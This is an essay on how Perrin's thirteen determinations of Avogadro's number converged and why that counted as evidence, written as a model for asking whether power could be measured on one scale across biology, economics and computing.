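# Could a common scale of power support agreement across fields, as Avogadro's number did for atoms?

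## How thirteen methods came to one value for Avogadro's number

Power is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, where an agent is anything that acts toward goals, such as an animal, a company, a state or a computer program. Some writers hold that agents of every kind tend to gain power, and they cite organisms, firms and artificial agents as separate evidence. A weed that takes over a field, a firm that buys its rivals and a program that hoards resources in a simulated world all seem to be examples of the same tendency. It is hard to tell whether they are, because nobody has a unit that measures both the weed's gain and the firm's.

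Physicists had a comparable difficulty with molecules until about 1910. Many experiments hinted that molecules exist, but the experiments had little in common. The French physicist Jean Perrin connected them through Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He measured N by watching tiny grains jitter and settle in water, then gathered the values that he and others had obtained from gases, the blue of the sky, the glow of hot bodies, electric charges and radioactive decay. *Atoms* (Perrin, 1916) lists thirteen determinations, all between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. Whether evidence about power from biology, economics and computer science could ever agree in this way depends largely on what sort of quantity N was.

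### Scales and consilience

How closely two measurements can agree depends on the type of scale they use. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers would preserve all the meaningful information.

On an ordinal scale only order has meaning, so any change that preserves order is allowed. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts talc at 1 and diamond at 10, and relabelling diamond as 1,000 would lose no information. On an interval scale, ratios of differences also have meaning, so the only changes allowed are x → αx + β, with α positive, which set a new unit and a new zero. Celsius temperature is the usual example. Warming a room from 10° to 30° is twice the change from 10° to 20°, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale has a fixed zero,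 so only the unit can change, by x → αx. Mass is measured on a ratio scale, so a stone with twice the mass of another in kilograms also has twice its mass in pounds.

Only results on a ratio scale can be said to agree to within 10 per cent, because moving the zero changes the percentage. With two ordinal rankings, one can check little more than whether the order matches.

Perrin's case offered a kind of support called consilience, which a hypothesis gains when separate classes of evidence, gathered independently, lead to it. The English philosopher William Whewell introduced the word in 1840. One of his examples was Newton's theory of gravitation, which Newton had built on the motions of the planets and the moon and which also explained the slow wobble of the earth's axis. Consilience does not require numbers, but Perrin's methods produced them, which made it possible for the methods to disagree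 badly.

### What Avogadro's number counts

By the late nineteenth century chemists had good values for the relative weights of molecules. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, gave the example of water and methane. Chemical reactions alone indicate that a water molecule weighs 18 times as much as a hydrogen atom and a methane molecule 16 times as much. Equal volumes of water vapour and methane, at the same temperature and pressure, also have masses in the ratio 18 to 16. The simplest explanation is Avogadro's hypothesis, that equal volumes of gas under the same conditions contain equal numbers of molecules.

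It follows that we can choose an amount of each substance so that every amount contains the same number of molecules. Perrin called this amount the gram-molecule, and chemists now call it the mole. It is 2 grams of hydrogen, 18 grams of water or 32 grams of oxygen. Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a mole.

Chemistry could not supply a value for Avogadro's number, N. Perrin pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), that the laws and formulae of chemistry would stay exactly the same if all atoms became a thousand or a billion times smaller together. This left room for doubt about whether atoms existed, and a value for N would at least give the doubters something definite to attack. *Evident atoms* (Bigg, 2008) describes chemists who regarded atoms as working tools with no tangible counterpart, and physicists who worried that the molecular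 theory of heat conflicted with the second law of thermodynamics.

N is a dimensioned quantity, meaning that it has a unit, particles per mole, and that any method can yield it after known conversions. The unit is partly a human choice. If chemists had based the mole on the ounce, N would be about 28 times larger, and everyone could convert between the two values. The mass of a molecule does not depend on that choice. An oxygen molecule has a mass of 32/N grams, so its mass can be calculated from N, and vice versa. Measuring the mass, charge or energy of a single particle therefore also gives N, provided that the corresponding amount for a whole mole is already known.

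### From a jittering grain to N

Microscopic grains in still water never come to rest. The botanist Robert Brown described this movement in 1827, and it is now called Brownian motion. Later observers ruled out obvious causes such as vibration and light. The French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy found the same motion at night in the country as beside a busy street, and cutting the light on the sample a thousandfold had no effect. Perrin added that the motion persists in droplets enclosed in quartz for thousands of years. The explanation that survived was that water molecules strike a grain from all sides and the blows do not quite cancel, so a small grain moves about irregularly.

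Early researchers tried to estimate a grain's speed, but its path is so jagged that the result depended on how often they recorded its position. Their estimates also implied a kinetic energy about 100,000 times too small. Albert Einstein, in 1905, and the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski instead used displacement, the straight-line distance between a grain's positions at the start and end of a fixed time interval.

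Einstein's formula follows in two steps. Write λ² for the mean of the squared displacement along one horizontal axis during a time t. Picture a narrow horizontal tube in which the concentration of grains falls from n₁ on the left to n₂ on the right over a distance λ. Suppose, crudely, that in the time t each grain jumps a distance λ to the left or the right with equal chance. Then ½n₁λ grains cross each unit of area going right and ½n₂λ cross going left, a net flow of ½(n₁ − n₂)λ. The diffusion coefficient D is, by definition, the number that makes the net flow equal to D(n₁ − n₂)t/λ. Setting the two expressions equal gives

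λ² = 2Dt.

Perrin gave this argument in *Atoms* and credited it to Einstein. He admitted that it is not a strict proof, but Einstein's full analysis gives the same equation.

The second step connects D with N. Let the grains stand in a vertical column until their distribution stops changing, and let w be the weight of one grain less the buoyancy of the water. Stokes's law for the drag on a slow sphere makes each grain sink at a speed w/(6πηa), where η is the viscosity of the water and a the radius of the grain. At equilibrium the downward drift must balance the upward diffusion, so

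D × (fall in concentration per unit height) = nw/(6πηa).

Now comes the bold assumption, that the grains press on their surroundings as the molecules of a thin gas do. At concentration n they exert a pressure nRT/N, where T is the absolute temperature and R the gas constant. The difference in pressure between the bottom and the top of a thin layer has to hold up the grains in the layer, which means that

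(RT/N) × (fall in concentration per unit height) = nw.

Divide one equation by the other. The weight and the concentration both drop out, leaving D = RT/(6πηaN). Put this into λ² = 2Dt and rearrange:

N = RTt/(3πηaλ²).

Every quantity on the right can be measured. R is 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. A thermometer gives T, a clock gives t, the flow of water in bulk gives η, and the microscope gives a and λ.

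Suppose the water is at 290 K with a viscosity of 0.0011 Pa·s, the grains have a radius of 0.5 µm, and their root-mean-square displacement along one axis over 30 seconds is 4.5 µm. The numerator is 8.314 × 290 × 30, or about 7.23 × 10⁴. The denominator is 3π × 0.0011 × (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) × (4.5 × 10⁻⁶)², or about 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁹. The other units cancel, giving N ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ per mole.

The same formula shows where the method can go wrong. N varies as the inverse square of the displacement λ, so overestimating λ by 5 per cent gives a value of N about 9 per cent too low. Because λ refers to a single axis, using the displacement across the whole horizontal plane instead gives half the correct value. The result also depends on the particle's radius and on the assumption that Stokes's law holds for a sphere a few ten-thousandths of a millimetre across.

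Perrin and his students checked the assumptions as well as the result. They marked the positions of grains every 30 seconds with a camera lucida, a device for tracing a microscope image on paper. If the motion is truly irregular, the displacements should scatter according to the laws of chance. Perrin took 500 displacements of grains of radius 0.367 µm, shifted them all to a common starting point, and counted the end points in successive rings around it. The counts closely matched the predictions. For a separate set of 360 displacements, the ratio of the mean displacement to the root-mean-square displacement was 0.886, against a predicted 0.894.

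In 1908 Victor Henri made the first precise test of Einstein's formula by filming moving grains, and his results conflicted with it. Perrin thought Henri's method was correct and never learned what had gone wrong. According to an editorial note in the Einstein Papers, measurements that same year by Perrin's doctoral student Chaudesaigues agreed very well with the theory. Perrin then measured how far grains rotate in a given time, for which Einstein's theory gives a separate equation that includes the cube of the radius. Einstein wrote to him in November 1909 that he would not have thought such a measurement feasible.

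### Grains that thin out like an atmosphere

Perrin's earlier experiment on the same grains did without displacements. Air grows thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their agitation scatters them, and its density halves about every 6 kilometres. If grains in water behave like heavy molecules, they should thin out in the same way over a much shorter distance. The balance of pressure and weight in the derivation above then gives, for concentrations n₀ and n at two levels a height h apart,

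(RT/N) ln(n₀/n) = (4/3)πa³(Δ − δ)gh,

where Δ is the density of the grains, δ that of the water and g the acceleration due to gravity.

Perrin obtained the grains from gamboge, a yellow resin that painters use, and sorted them by size in a centrifuge. In his most careful run he started with a kilogram and after several months had a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains. Using grains of radius 0.212 µm, he counted some 13,000 at four levels 30 µm apart and found concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. An exact geometric progression would run 100, 48, 23, 11.1. The concentration therefore halved about every 30 µm. In air the halving distance is about 200 million times longer, so each grain must weigh, in water, about 200 million times as much as a molecule of air. The series gave N = 7.05 × 10²³. A later one with larger and more uniform grains gave 6.82 × 10²³.

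Here N depends on the cube of the radius, so an error of 2 per cent in the radius becomes 6 per cent in N. Perrin therefore measured the radius from the length of rows of touching grains, from the number of grains in a known mass, and from the speed at which a cloud of them sank. In his two most careful series the three results differed by less than 1 per cent on average. To test whether the value of N would hold under other conditions, he varied the volume of the grains fiftyfold, changed the resin, and replaced the water with a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous, in which the grains were lighter than the liquid and gathered at the top. A co-worker repeated the counts at temperatures from −9 to 60 °C. N stayed between 6.5 and 7.2 × 10²³ throughout.

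Before the experiment, nothing had ruled out a very different value of N. The grains could all have sunk to the bottom, which would have meant an enormous N, or shown no visible thinning with height, which would have meant a tiny one.

### How energies and charges became values of N

Several of the thirteen methods yield the energy or electric charge of a single particle without counting anything, and two constants convert these results into N.

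The gas constant R comes from ordinary work with gases. For one mole of any thin gas, pressure times volume equals RT, so a pressure gauge and a thermometer are enough to find it. The Faraday constant F is the charge that must pass through a solution to release one mole of hydrogen atoms, about 96,500 coulombs. Both are amounts per mole, and a chemist can measure both without any opinion on whether molecules exist. Divide each by N and the result belongs to a single particle:

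k = R/N and e = F/N.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the average energy of a particle at a given temperature, and e is the elementary charge, the size of the charge on one electron. Measuring k gives N as R/k, and measuring e gives it as F/e. Ramasesha (2011), in *Experimental determination of the Avogadro constant*, notes that many of the dozens of methods developed since 1860 find N this way. A common scale of power would need counterparts to R and F, quantities that people in each field can already measure and that convert their readings into one unit.

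The remaining families of methods use different bridging equations, which are the formulas for calculating N from instrument readings. They also have different error models, which describe how each can go wrong and by how much.

**Gas viscosity** was the oldest route to Avogadro's number, N. The viscosity η of a gas depends on its density d, the mean speed G of its molecules and the mean distance L that a molecule travels between collisions: η = dGL/3. Once L is known, N and the molecular diameter D can be found from two equations. The first is πND² = v/(√2·L), where v is the volume of a mole of the gas. The second is πND³/6 = B, where B is the total volume of the molecules, obtained from van der Waals's equation for compressed gases. Both equations treat molecules as hard spheres, which they are not. *Atoms* puts the probable error at about 30 per cent, while Perrin's 1909 paper had allowed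 perhaps 40. The value in his final list, 6.2 × 10²³, is also the most favourable one. It comes from argon, whose molecules are single atoms and so come closest to spheres. Oxygen gave 4.0 × 10²³, nitrogen 4.5 × 10²³ and carbon monoxide 5.0 × 10²³.

**Light scattering.** The sky is blue because air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. By Lord Rayleigh's formula, a unit length of air scatters a fraction s = 32π³(μ − 1)²/(3MΛ⁴) of the light, where μ is the refractive index of air, Λ the wavelength and M the number of molecules per unit volume. N is M times the volume of a mole. Dust and water droplets also scatter light, and an observer who attributes that light to the molecules gets too low a value for N. Perrin printed a question mark beside this result.

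**Radiation.** A hot cavity with a small opening glows with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. Max Planck's law for the energy density at frequency ν is u = (8πhν³/c³)/(exp(hν/kT) − 1), where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. The position of the peak gives the ratio h/k, the total energy then gives k, and N is R/k. The radiated energy is hard to measure in absolute units, and the source must be close to a perfect radiator. The calculation also uses the cube of the peak wavelength, so a 1 per cent error in that wavelength becomes an error of about 3 per cent in N.

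**Electric charge.** A charged droplet falls through air at a speed v₀ and rises at a speed v₁ when an electric field E pulls it upward. If the drag follows Stokes's law, the droplet's charge q is given by qE = 6πηa(v₀ + v₁), where η is now the viscosity of air and the radius a is calculated from the falling speed. The measured charges are whole multiples of e, and N is F/e. The main error comes from Stokes's law, which, as Perrin warned, breaks down in gases when a droplet is hardly larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. Without a correction, the charge comes out too large and N too small.

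**Radioactivity.** Radium expels alpha particles, which are helium atoms that carry a double charge. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them one at a time from the kicks of an electrometer needle and found that a gram of radium by itself emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ per second. Other measurements showed that the same gram produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium a year. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so the bridging equation is a plain proportion:

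N = (particles per year) × 22,400/0.039 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³.

The main risk is losing some of the helium or letting other gases mix with it. Rutherford and Geiger also measured the charge on an alpha particle. Half of that charge, 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units or about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, is the elementary charge, and F/e is again about 6.2 × 10²³. Perrin obtained two further values from the rate at which radium disappears and from the heat it gives off. These two calculations and the one from helium all use the figure of 3.4 × 10¹⁰, so a counting error would have shifted all three values in the same direction.

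### The thirteen values

The table below gives the values of N listed at the end of *Atoms*, in units of 10²³ per mole. The last column compares each value with the modern one.

| Phenomenon | N | Difference from the modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 | +3% |
| Brownian motion: vertical distribution of grains | 6.83 | +13% |
| Brownian motion: displacements | 6.88 | +14% |
| Brownian motion: rotations | 6.5 | +8% |
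| Brownian motion: diffusion | 6.9 | +15% |
| Light scattering near a fluid's critical point | 7.5 | +25% |
| Light scattering: blue of the sky | 6.0 (?) | 0% |
| Radiation from a black body | 6.4 | +6% |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 6.8 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: charge on alpha particles | 6.25 | +4% |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 6.4 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 7.1 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 6.0 | 0% |

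The highest value is a quarter larger than the lowest. This is close agreement for a number that could have been wrong by many powers of ten. Perrin thought the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty", though physicists and philosophers have since argued about exactly what it proved.

He also noticed that the thirteen equations, which share N as an unknown, can be combined into twelve that don't contain it. Each of the twelve relates quantities that people can observe directly. With one of them, a physicist can measure the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron and predict how fast grains a thousandth of a millimetre across will spread through water. If the prediction fails, someone made a mistake at the furnace or the microscope. Doing the same for power would require formulas that predict what an economist measures from what an ecologist measures,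 with errors small enough that a failed prediction would be detectable.

The errors in the list are systematic. The thirteen values average about 6.6, and eleven of them are too high. The four from Brownian motion lie within about 6 per cent of one another, but all are 8 to 15 per cent above the modern figure, so their agreement made them look more accurate than they were. A simple mistake in the size of the grains does not explain this excess, because it would shift the result from the vertical distribution about three times as much as the one from displacements, and those two results are nearly equal.

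Later methods narrowed the range quickly. *History and progress in the accurate determination of the Avogadro constant* (Becker, 2001) gives a value of 6.064 × 10²³ from Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment in 1917. The most precise method used silicon crystals. Researchers use X-rays to measure the spacing of the atoms in a nearly perfect crystal, and from it calculate the volume each atom occupies. Dividing the volume of a mole of silicon by that volume gives N. By 2001 this work had produced a value of 6.0221335 × 10²³, with an uncertainty of about one part in two million.

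In May 2019 the International System of Units fixed Avogadro's number at exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ per mole, so a mole is now that many particles by definition. Laboratories that once measured the number use the same silicon spheres to realise the kilogram.

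## Why that agreement counted as evidence

Scientific opinion on molecules changed within a few years. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had described atoms as a convenient mode of representation, then reversed his position in the 1909 edition of his textbook. Azzouni (2023), in *Smith, Smith and Seth, and Newton on "Taking to Be True"*, also quotes the chemist Walther Nernst. Nernst wrote in one edition of his textbook that the molecular theory "begins to lose its hypothetical character" and in a later edition that the theory had lost that character.

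Philosophers and historians still disagree about what Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number, N, gave people reason to believe. Some think the values established that molecules exist, while others think they established something less, such as a firm link between molecular theory and measurement. This disagreement matters for power because measurements of power could resemble Perrin's in some ways and still lack whatever made his convincing.

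### The argument from coincidence

If molecules did not exist, it would be a strange coincidence for thirteen different experiments to give nearly the same value for Avogadro's number. In *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Coko compares this reasoning to the way we treat witnesses. When several witnesses tell the same story without having had a chance to confer, we believe them because they are unlikely to have invented the same details.

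Wesley Salmon, in 1984, turned the coincidence into an argument about causes. Suppose two houses on a street go dark at the same moment. Neither blackout caused the other, and a failed substation explains both. Once we know that the substation has failed, learning that one house is dark gives no further reason to expect the other to be. In symbols, a common cause C of two events A and B satisfies

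P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

The same equation holds when C is absent, and A and B are each more likely with C than without it. In Perrin's case, A and B might be the values of N from radium and from grains in water, and C the existence of molecules.

In 1983, Nancy Cartwright presented the argument as an inference to the most probable cause. Any one experiment might produce an artefact, a result caused by the apparatus or the assumptions rather than by molecules, but thirteen different set-ups would be unlikely to produce artefacts of the same size.

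How unlikely the agreement was depends on which values were possible beforehand. Suppose that, if molecules did not exist, each method could give any value within a range of ten powers of ten, with every power of ten equally likely. The chance that a second value falls within 25 per cent of the first is then about 1 in 50. The chance that twelve further values all fall that close independently is (1/50)¹², or about 4 in 10²¹. But if all thirteen methods depend on one assumption that could produce the agreement by itself, the agreement might not be surprising.

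Stathis Psillos put the argument in terms of probabilities, as Chen and Hricko (2023), in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, explain. Let p be the probability of the atomic hypothesis before the measurements. Let f be the probability of getting the observed value if the hypothesis is false, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes's theorem the probability afterwards is

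p / (p + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2 and f = 1/1,000, this comes to 0.996. With p = 1/1,000 and the same f, it is only about 0.5. Psillos therefore needs a starting probability that is not very low, and he thinks Perrin supplied one by ruling out other causes of Brownian motion. Chen and Hricko object that the "atomic hypothesis" is ambiguous. If it means only that matter is discontinuous, they doubt that it explains enough to justify more than a very low starting probability. If it includes the detailed kinetic theory, which treats heat as molecular motion, they deny that Perrin confirmed it.

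Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, looks for the decisive evidence more in the detailed work on Brownian motion than in the list of thirteen. On her reading, Perrin tested the molecular explanation severely, meaning that it would probably have failed his checks if it had been false. For example, his plot of 500 displacements would have shown a slow current in the water, because the current would have pushed the end points to one side.

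### What Perrin used the agreement for

Coko argues that philosophers went wrong by reading only Perrin's finished accounts, and goes through Perrin's earlier papers in order. In 1901 Perrin already thought it unremarkable that molecular hypotheses explained the known behaviour of gases, since physicists had designed them to explain it. He thought better evidence would come from finding the same molecular magnitudes through unrelated phenomena.

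In 1908 Perrin first calculated the pressure that a single grain exerts, and so its mean kinetic energy, from the way grains thin out with height. This energy nearly matched the one that kinetic theory gave for a molecule of gas. N became central to his work only afterwards. It was convenient because other molecular magnitudes, such as the charge of the electron, could be converted into it. By the end of 1908, measurements of that charge at Cambridge put N between 4.3 and 9.6 × 10²³, radiation from hot bodies gave 6.1 or 7.7, radioactivity gave between 6.2 and 7.7, and Perrin's value was 7.05.

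Coko distinguishes two ways such results can be independent. They are theoretically independent if the methods use different assumptions, and genetically independent if the researchers did not adjust their work to one another's. Perrin was aware of the risk of adjustment and thought it lucky that most of the determinations had been made at about the same time, by people who did not know each other's results.

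He also used the agreement to defend his methods. The height experiment relied on several doubtful assumptions, including that Stokes's law of drag holds for microscopic grains and that a thin suspension of grains obeys the gas laws. No single experiment could establish both the value of N and the assumptions used to get it. If a quite different method gave the same value, serious errors in either became less likely. This reasoning fails if both methods contain the same error.

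The measurements could have disagreed, and some did. Victor Henri in France, The Svedberg in Sweden and Max Seddig in Germany all failed to verify Einstein's formula for displacements. Seddig blamed his own method. Henri concluded that the formula did not apply to his grains, which suited French physicists who thought that electric forces from ions also drove the motion. Perrin trusted his height experiments and suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He changed his mind when he and his students measured displacements on grains of known radius and the results agreed with the height experiments.

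Robert Hudson takes this episode as a sign that Perrin was calibrating, using the one method he trusted, the height distribution, to check the others. If Hudson is right, the number of methods matters less than the quality of the best one. A similar argument about power would have to start from one measure that people already had good reason to trust.

### Thirteen measurements can be worth two

Averaging several measurements reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose that k methods each have an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two methods have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, then divides by k²:

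[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

The average of m fully independent measurements would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of measurements:

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For k = 13 and ρ = 0.5, m is 13/7, or about 1.9, so thirteen methods whose errors are half shared, in this sense, determine N slightly less well than two independent ones would. Adding more methods of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. With ρ = 0.1, the thirteen methods would be equivalent to about 5.9 independent ones.

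Shared errors also make the results look more reliable than they are. An error common to every method moves all the values together, so the expected variance among them is only σ²(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the methods agree more closely, whether or not they are right.

Perrin's list gives some sign of this. His thirteen values have a standard deviation of about 0.45 × 10²³. If their errors had been independent, the typical error in the average would have been about 0.12 × 10²³. The average was actually too high by 0.57 × 10²³, more than four times as much. With ρ = 0.5, the same scatter would imply a typical error of about 0.47 × 10²³, so an error of the size observed would not be unusual. This does not show that ρ was 0.5. Perrin's choice of the most favourable viscosity value also raised the average.

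An error of 10 per cent in N barely weakens the case for molecules, since N might have been wrong by many powers of ten. The case would be weaker if the estimates shared an assumption that could make them agree even if molecules did not exist.

### Why the Brownian values were too high

The four Brownian values are all 8 to 15 per cent above the modern figure, which suggests a common source of error. Perrin's group used grains from the height experiments to measure displacements. According to Coko, both methods gave 7.05 × 10²³ in 1909, which is 17 per cent too high.

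A wrong radius cannot explain this by itself, since it would have distorted the height value far more than the displacement value. An error in Stokes's law would affect the displacement value directly. If water resisted the grains 14 per cent more than the law predicts, the displacement method would overestimate N by 14 per cent. The equation for the height distribution contains no drag, so the error would affect it only through the radius. The editorial note *Brownian Motion* records that critics challenged Perrin on Stokes's law and that he then checked it for his grains. He measured the radius in three ways, and only the one based on sinking speed used the law. A 14 per cent error in the drag would have made that radius about 6 per cent too small, but the three results differed by less than 1 per cent on average.

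In January 1911 Einstein raised another possibility, asking Perrin whether the suspended grains might have swollen by soaking up liquid. Jacques Bancelin, who worked with Perrin, had measured how much such grains thicken a liquid and found a far larger effect than Einstein's theory predicted. Einstein's student Ludwig Hopf traced part of the gap to a mistake in Einstein's calculation, but the corrected coefficient was still only 2.5, while Bancelin had measured 3.9. Einstein thought the swelling would affect Brownian motion too slightly to have been noticed.

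Swelling by the full factor of 3.9/2.5 would increase the radius by 16 per cent and raise the displacement value by as much. It would barely change the height distribution, because water inside a grain adds nothing to the grain's weight in water. The editorial note *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* reports that Bancelin later reduced his coefficient to 2.9 and calculated an N of 7.0 × 10²³. Einstein's corrected theory gave 6.56 × 10²³. A coefficient of 2.9 implies an increase in radius of only about 5 per cent.

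All the Brownian values depended on Perrin's assumption that a grain has the same mean kinetic energy as a molecule in the surrounding liquid. If grains had 12 per cent less energy than molecules, all four methods would overestimate N by about 14 per cent. Physicists around 1910 could not take the equality for granted. Modern physics retains it, so the excess probably came from the measurements, though none of the errors above accounts for all of it.

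### Grains and the molecular realm

Smith and Seth (2020), in *Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality*, centre their account on this assumption. They treat Perrin's work as theory-mediated measurement, in which a researcher measures something accessible and uses a theory to calculate something that is not. Perrin measured the mean kinetic energy of grains, but his values for molecules depended on the assumption that molecules had the same energy. That assumption became more doubtful between 1908 and 1913, as experiments on alpha particles, ionization and radiation gave significantly lower values for the molecular magnitudes.

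*Brownian Motion and Molecular Reality* still credits Perrin with doing more than any of his contemporaries to promote theory-mediated measurement, which became standard in microphysics. But one of its chapters, *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), argues that without the assumption that grains and molecules have equal energies, the Brownian results are conclusive evidence of constant small, random, highly localised fluctuations in the liquid, which a continuous fluid could not produce, but not of the existence of molecules.

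Alan Chalmers had defended an argument from coincidence, but after reading Smith and Seth he wrote that earlier publications on Perrin, including his own, would need reconsideration. *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy* (Miyake and Smith 2023) places the first stable measurements of molecular properties after the late 1920s, when physicists could apply quantum mechanics to spectra.

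The doubt is strongest when the Brownian methods are considered alone. Rutherford's value of N, 6.25 × 10²³, came from the charge on alpha particles and did not depend on the energy of grains in water. Brownian motion gave about 6.8 × 10²³. If the grains had had a tenth of a molecule's energy, the Brownian value would have been ten times too large, and comparing it with Rutherford's would have revealed the error. The agreement therefore tested whether grains and molecules had equal energies, though only to within 10 per cent or so. Anyone who accepts the methods based on radioactivity has good reason to believe that Perrin did learn something about molecules from his grains.

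### Evidence within a theory

van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, denies that the main issue was whether molecules are real. Scientists had a more practical complaint about the kinetic theory. It contained quantities, such as the mass of a molecule and the number in a sample, to which no measurement could assign a definite value. Perrin completed a century of work to supply those values, which van Fraassen calls empirical grounding.

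Newton's followers had faced a similar complaint about mass. They could calculate ratios of masses from the accelerations of two weights hung over a pulley, but only by assuming Newton's laws. Van Fraassen accepts this dependence on theory. Following the mathematician Hermann Weyl, he asks that measurements and the theory together fix a value for each significant quantity, and that different methods give the same value.

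A theory could meet these demands trivially if it would have fitted any possible data. Van Fraassen therefore adds a condition from the philosopher Clark Glymour that the same measurements could have refuted the hypothesis if their results had been different. For example, the gas law PV = RT contains an unknown constant, R. One measurement gives P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30, so R = 0.2. A second gives P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15, so R is again 0.2. If the second temperature had been 11, no single value of R would have fitted both measurements.

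Molecular theory had already failed in this way. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and the results seemed incompatible with Avogadro's hypothesis. He later said he would like to remove the word "atom" from science. The specific heats of gases were also a problem. If molecules were smooth hard spheres, the specific heat at constant pressure should have been 1.67 times that at constant volume, but measurements gave 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell said in 1860 that this overturned the whole hypothesis. Given these failures, agreement on N was an achievement.

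Van Fraassen concedes that Perrin's results can still be read as evidence that molecules exist, but he finds this reading strange because Perrin took the particulate structure of matter for granted and modelled molecules as hard elastic spheres. He still faces Salmon's question, because it is hard to see why experiments on radium and on a yellow resin should give the same value for Avogadro's number if nothing like molecules exists. Van Fraassen can answer that science is entitled to use a well-grounded theory without explaining its success, but readers who want that explanation will find this unsatisfying.

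For power, his account is easier to satisfy than Salmon's. Economists and ecologists could adopt one theory of agents and goals and use it to obtain consistent values for power. This would make the theory testable, but it would not by itself show that firms and weeds share an underlying property.

### Counting particles

Chen and Hricko start from Perrin's observation that chemical laws would look the same however small atoms were. Chemistry supplied ratios, which could hold even if matter were continuous, but a mole can contain a definite number of particles only if there are separate things to count. They conclude that Perrin justified belief in molecules in a minimal sense, as discrete particles with definite weights that are too small to see.

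In their view, Perrin confirmed Avogadro's hypothesis and the claim that substances consist of molecules. He did not confirm the rest of the theory, including the kinetic theory's account of molecular motion and the false claim that all atoms of an element are identical and indivisible. He used the kinetic theory and Einstein's equations as instruments for finding N, and they could be useful for that without being true descriptions.

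Chen and Hricko admit that their test does not suit every case, since some real things, such as continuous substances, cannot be counted, while fictional characters can be. They restrict the test to experiments and point out that scientists never found the number of particles per unit of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat.

A harder objection is that a stable number need not be a count. The gas constant R also has the same value in many experiments, but it does not count anything. The evidence that N counts particles comes from details of particular experiments, such as the separate kicks that alpha particles gave to Rutherford's electrometer and the charges on droplets, which were always whole multiples of one amount. On this reading, the example of N is little help with power unless power also comes in separate units, which nobody has shown.

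### Conditions for a similar argument

A case like Perrin's has to meet five conditions. The readings above do not all require the same ones.

1. There is one target quantity. All the readings require this. Smith and Seth also want a reason to think that whatever researchers actually measure stands in the right relation to the target, as the energy of a grain does to the energy of a molecule. For Chen and Hricko the target must be a number of discrete things.

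2. Each method has a bridging equation, which converts its readings into the target quantity. Again all the readings need one. For van Fraassen and for Smith and Seth these equations are the heart of the case, while Chen and Hricko use them without claiming that the theory behind them is true.

3. Each method has a stated error. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 6.2 and 6.8 agree. Salmon, Cartwright and Coko need this to judge how surprising the agreement is, and van Fraassen asks for agreement within appropriate margins. Smith and Seth need it to judge whether the lower values from other experiments cast doubt on Perrin's. Chen and Hricko can manage with rougher limits, provided the number is definite.

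4. The methods do not share their main errors. The arguments of Salmon, Cartwright and Coko fail without this, and Smith and Seth's criticism is that the Brownian methods shared an untested assumption. Van Fraassen does not require it, since methods can ground a quantity while relying on the same theory. Chen and Hricko do not make it part of their test either.

5. The methods had a real chance of disagreeing. Van Fraassen requires this explicitly. Salmon, Cartwright and Coko also need it, because agreement that was bound to happen is no coincidence. Smith and Seth need it if other experiments are to test the link between grains and molecules, and Chen and Hricko need it at least to show that N is constant across substances. Two indices of corporate power that both depend mainly on revenue would fail here, since they would rank large firms in much the same way whatever those firms could actually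 bring about.

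## The case for a single numerical scale of power

A case like Perrin's begins with one target quantity. Some writers think power could be such a quantity, and that an agent has a certain amount of it, as a hot stove contains a certain amount of energy. No single author defends this whole view. Its ambition comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and its formulas come from computer scientists who have tried to define power exactly enough for a program to calculate it.

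### Russell's comparison with energy

In *Power*, Russell (1938) set out to prove that power is the fundamental concept in social science "in the same sense in which Energy is the fundamental concept in physics". He thought that power, like energy, has many forms, including wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion. He considered none of them more basic than the rest, because each can produce the others. A conqueror can become rich, and a rich man can pay for soldiers or propaganda. A study of wealth alone is therefore incomplete, and Russell wanted social scientists to look for the laws by which one form of power turns into another.

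Physicists had found such laws for energy in the nineteenth century. James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in a tank of water, and found that the same amount of work always warmed the water by the same amount. This fixed conversion rate let physicists measure work and heat in one unit. Nobody has found a comparable rate between money and votes. A million dollars may decide one election and make no difference to another. In his introduction to George Orwell's *Review of Russell's Power*, Peter Stone wrote that few would say Russell had fulfilled his ambition.

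Russell saw part of the difficulty. He defined power as "the production of intended effects" and thought this made it quantitative. Two people who want the same things are easy to compare if one gets everything the other gets and more. But suppose two artists both want to paint good pictures and get rich, and one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich. Russell thought there was no way to tell which had more power. He allowed only the rough judgement that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few.

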